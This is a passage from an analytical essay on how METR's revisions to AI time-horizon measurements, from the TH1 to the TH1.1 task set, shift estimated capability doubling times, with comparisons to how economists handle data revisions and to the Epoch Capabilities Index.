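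METR lists its revisions as percentages, which makes the largest one look smaller than it is. The horizon of GPT-4 1106 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, but measured in doublings, the fall is about twice as large as the rise.

### Why the new estimate lies outside the old interval

The t interval for the TH1 fit runs from 147 to 212 days. The TH1.1 estimate of 138 days is below this interval, though no model or release date had changed.

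The interval is calculated from the scatter around the fitted line. The TH1 horizons happened to lie close to their line, with a typical deviation of 0.36 doublings compared with 0.60 under TH1.1, but this did not protect the estimate against a revision. As with other errors that the models share, most of the revision changed the slope of the line instead of adding to the scatter. A line fitted through the revisions accounts for 70% of their variation.

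A 95% interval is also meant to contain the true value, not the next estimate, which has its own error. If two independent studies are equally precise, the second estimate falls inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. But the two estimates here should have agreed more closely than independent ones, because they are based on the same models and most of the same tasks.

METR calculates its interval by redrawing tasks, so the interval allows for a different task set. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), which is just inside the old interval. But METR warns against treating this as reassuring, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the tasks in TH1.1 were also in TH1.

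A rough calculation shows how much difference the overlap makes. If the estimate behaves like an average over independent tasks, each with variance σ², the variance of the change is

σ² × (1/170 + 1/228 − 2 × 155 / (170 × 228)).

The square root of this variance is the typical change for an overlapping task set, and it equals 62% of the standard error of the TH1 estimate. For 228 entirely new tasks, the last term would disappear and the typical change would be 132% of the standard error. METR's estimate moved by 1.9 standard errors on a logarithmic scale. That is an unremarkable 1.4 times the typical change for an entirely new task set, but three times the typical change for an overlapping one. Treating the 53 altered tasks as new lowers the second ratio to two. The calculation ignores task families, run-to-run variation and differences in the list of models, so it can't settle why the estimate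 moved, but it supports METR's view that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

If so, TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different quantities, and neither doubling time is simply a mistaken version of the other. METR considers the new task set better overall and accepts the break between the two versions, but acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks.

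### The joined series back to 2019

For the full period, METR combines the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the TH1.1 values for later models, because rerunning the three old models would have required substantial changes to its testing setup. The combined series gives a doubling time of 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 for TH1 alone. The revision barely changed the long-run estimate, although it raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by 26%.

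The formula for revisions explains most of this. Joining the series sets the revisions of the three oldest models to zero, and those models strongly affect the slope because their dates are far from the average. The revisions then start at zero in 2019, drop in 2023 and rise in 2025, so a straight line through them is almost flat. Its slope for all ten models is a tenth of the slope for the seven alone, which would shorten a doubling time of 196 days by about six days. METR's own series contains more models, so its figure differs slightly.

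The agreement between 195.8 and 196.5 days is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust to the choice of tasks. If TH1.1 had also halved the horizons of the three oldest models, the doubling time would have fallen to about 174 days. A revision that large seems unlikely for GPT-2, because its two-second horizon depends mainly on the SWAA tasks, while the added tasks all came from HCAST and take people at least a minute. It is harder to say for GPT-3.5, whose horizon is closer to the range of the HCAST tasks.

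### Comparing METR's headline figures

METR's doubling times are comparable only if they have the same start date and task set. The table lists the main ones up to February 2026. The February figures come from akimakimov's log and predate the correction of 3 March.

| Published | Start of window | Task set | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | TH1 | 207 | 166 to 240 |
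| January 2026 | 2019 | TH1 | 196 | 162 to 223 |
| January 2026 | 2019 | Joined | 196 | – |
| February 2026 | 2019 | Joined | 183 | – |
| January 2026 | 2023 | TH1 | 165 | 129 to 211 |
| January 2026 | 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| February 2026 | 2023 | TH1.1 | 123 | 100 to 149 |
| January 2026 | 2024 | TH1 | 109 | – |
| January 2026 | 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 | – |

The first two rows share a start date and a task set, so the drop from 207 to 196 days, a 6% faster pace, mainly reflects the models released in between. The doubling time also falls from 207 days in the March 2025 estimate to 89 days in the TH1.1 estimate for the period since 2024, but those two estimates use different models, windows and tasks. Within January 2026 alone, METR's figures ranged from 89 to 196 days.

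Two nearly equal figures can be just as misleading. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, close to METR's later figure of 131. But the 135-day figure covers only that year's models and uses TH1, while METR's starts in 2023 and uses TH1.1.

The November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, about 110 days, comes from TH2 and so belongs to none of these series. News reports have also confused the original figure with later ones. Newsroom America said METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that chart, from March 2025, showed seven. Four months is roughly the TH1.1 estimate for the period since 2023. Readers who rely on the article will conclude that the pace has barely changed since the chart first appeared.

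### How economists keep track of revisions

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a quarter's output within weeks, then revise it as tax records and surveys come in. They also change definitions every few years. In *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), Dean Croushore and Tom Stark assembled US economic statistics as they stood in each quarter since late 1965. Each column is a version of the data, called a vintage, and each row is a period, so a row shows how the figure for one quarter changed over the years. In a 2003 paper, they repeated well-known studies with different vintages and found that only some of the results held.

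Such archives can be used to judge forecasts fairly. Suppose that in February 2025 someone used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TH1 horizon of 56 minutes and a doubling time of 207 days to predict the best horizon on the day of GPT-5's release. They would have predicted 97 minutes. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, so the forecast was half a doubling too low. Against the TH1.1 value of 214 minutes, it was 1.1 doublings too low. More than half of that second error comes from a change of tasks that the forecaster could not have known about.

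Economists also ask whether revisions are news or noise, a distinction that Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro applied to US output in *News or Noise* (1986). Revisions are news if the first estimate makes the best use of the information available, because they then reflect only new information and nobody can predict them from the estimate. They are noise if the first estimate is the true value plus a measurement error. In that case, high estimates tend to come down later and low ones tend to go up, so users can anticipate the revisions by discounting extreme values. Mankiw and Shapiro found that the revisions to output growth behaved mostly like news.

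METR's correction of March 2026 resembles noise, since it lowered the strongest models' horizons and a reader who knew about the penalty could have predicted it. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 resembles neither noise nor news. Among the seven models, short horizons got shorter and long ones got longer, with a correlation of 0.85 between the revision and the logarithm of the original horizon. The new horizons are roughly proportional to the old ones raised to the power of 1.26. The closest parallel in economics is a change of definition, after which statistical agencies recalculate the old figures where they can and mark a break in the series where they can't.

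METR already follows much of this practice. It keeps the TH1 horizons beside the TH1.1 ones on its web page, publishes its code and raw data, and has a dated log of updates. But the label "TH1.1" can refer to the values before or after 3 March 2026, so anyone who cites a doubling time should give the date of the data as well as the name of the task set.

Recalculating the estimate on a fixed set of models at each update would separate the effect of revisions from the effect of new data. The next table shows this calculation for the small dataset in five steps, starting with the twelve models in METR's comparison table that have a TH1 horizon.

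| Step | Models | Doubling time (days) | Change in slope (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 horizons of all twelve models | 12 | 182 | |
| Drop the five without a TH1.1 horizon | 7 | 174 | +0.09 |
| Replace TH1 with TH1.1 horizons | 7 | 138 | +0.55 |
| Add Claude Opus 4.6 at 870 minutes | 8 | 131 | +0.15 |
| Correct Claude Opus 4.6 to 719 minutes | 8 | 133 | −0.04 |

The doubling time fell by 49 days between the first and last rows. The new tasks account for nearly three quarters of the change in slope, and the new model, Claude Opus 4.6, accounts for a fifth. Someone who saw only those two rows might credit the model for the drop. The second row is easy to overlook, but it shows that dropping models nobody retested changes the estimate, even though no values are revised or added.

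### Scores that change without a new test

In METR's method, each model has its own curve, so a new model leaves the horizons of the others alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index works differently. Epoch AI estimates the capability C of every model and the difficulty D of every benchmark together, from a curve like the one METR uses:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

The parameter α describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose α is 1 and an old model has a result on only one benchmark, where it scored 60%. Its estimated capability is then D + 0.41, where D is the benchmark's estimated difficulty. If results from newer models lower D by 0.2, the old model's estimated capability also falls by 0.2, even though nobody has tested it again.

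The scale can also shift. When it launched the index in 2025, Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Suppose their estimated capabilities are 1 and 2, so that one unit is worth 20 points and a model with a capability of 3 scores 170. If new results raise GPT-5's capability to 2.2, one unit is worth only 16.7 points, and the third model drops to 163 even though its own capability hasn't changed. Yearly gains in points shrink by a sixth wherever the underlying capabilities stay the same. A change of scale doesn't affect the ratio between the gains of two periods, but new difficulty estimates can still alter it.

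Under joint estimation, existing time horizons would also change when new models are added. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve common to all 26 AIs in their data, so adding another would slightly change the horizons of the rest. The same applies to METR's variant in which all models share one β. These methods predict better, but their horizons are never final, which makes it more important to archive the whole series whenever someone publishes a trend.

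### Allowing for future revisions

The intervals leave out revisions of this kind, and METR has too few past revisions to estimate how much wider the intervals should be. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the average size of its past revisions to output growth, which it can calculate from decades of quarterly figures. METR's series since 2023 has only one large revision with a known size, the 26% increase in slope from TH1 to TH1.1.

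A single revision is little evidence of how large revisions usually are. If revisions follow a normal distribution around zero, the 95% range for the next one extends to 12.7 times the size of the last one in either direction, for the same reason that the t multiplier is so large with only three models. On a logarithmic scale, this means the slope could rise or fall by a factor of about 20. With three past revisions of this size, the factor would be 2.1, and with ten it would be 1.7.

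An analyst can avoid this only by assuming a typical size for future revisions. If the seven-model slope's revision of 0.0015 doublings per day equals one standard deviation of future revisions, combining it with the t interval widens the range for the doubling time from 111 to 181 days to 94 to 260 days. If future revisions are typically half as large, the range is 105 to 201 days. Both ranges count some measurement error twice, because part of it already appears in the scatter. Choosing between them is a judgment, and a single revision is too little evidence to call either one a 95% interval.

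When a revision is likely to go in one direction, an analyst should shift the estimate that way instead of widening the interval on both sides. For example, Alexander Barry tried other ways of fitting the curve in METR's March 2026 note, and most of them lower recent horizons. An analyst who finds those alternatives more convincing should use the lower values now.

With the formula for revisions, we can calculate in advance how much a particular change would affect the estimate. If METR lowered the horizons of all five 2025 models by 20% and left the GPT-4 versions alone, the seven-model doubling time would rise from 138 to 146 days. If a later task set doubled the horizons of both GPT-4 versions, the doubling time would be 168 days. Those doubled horizons would be near the upper ends of the two versions' current intervals.
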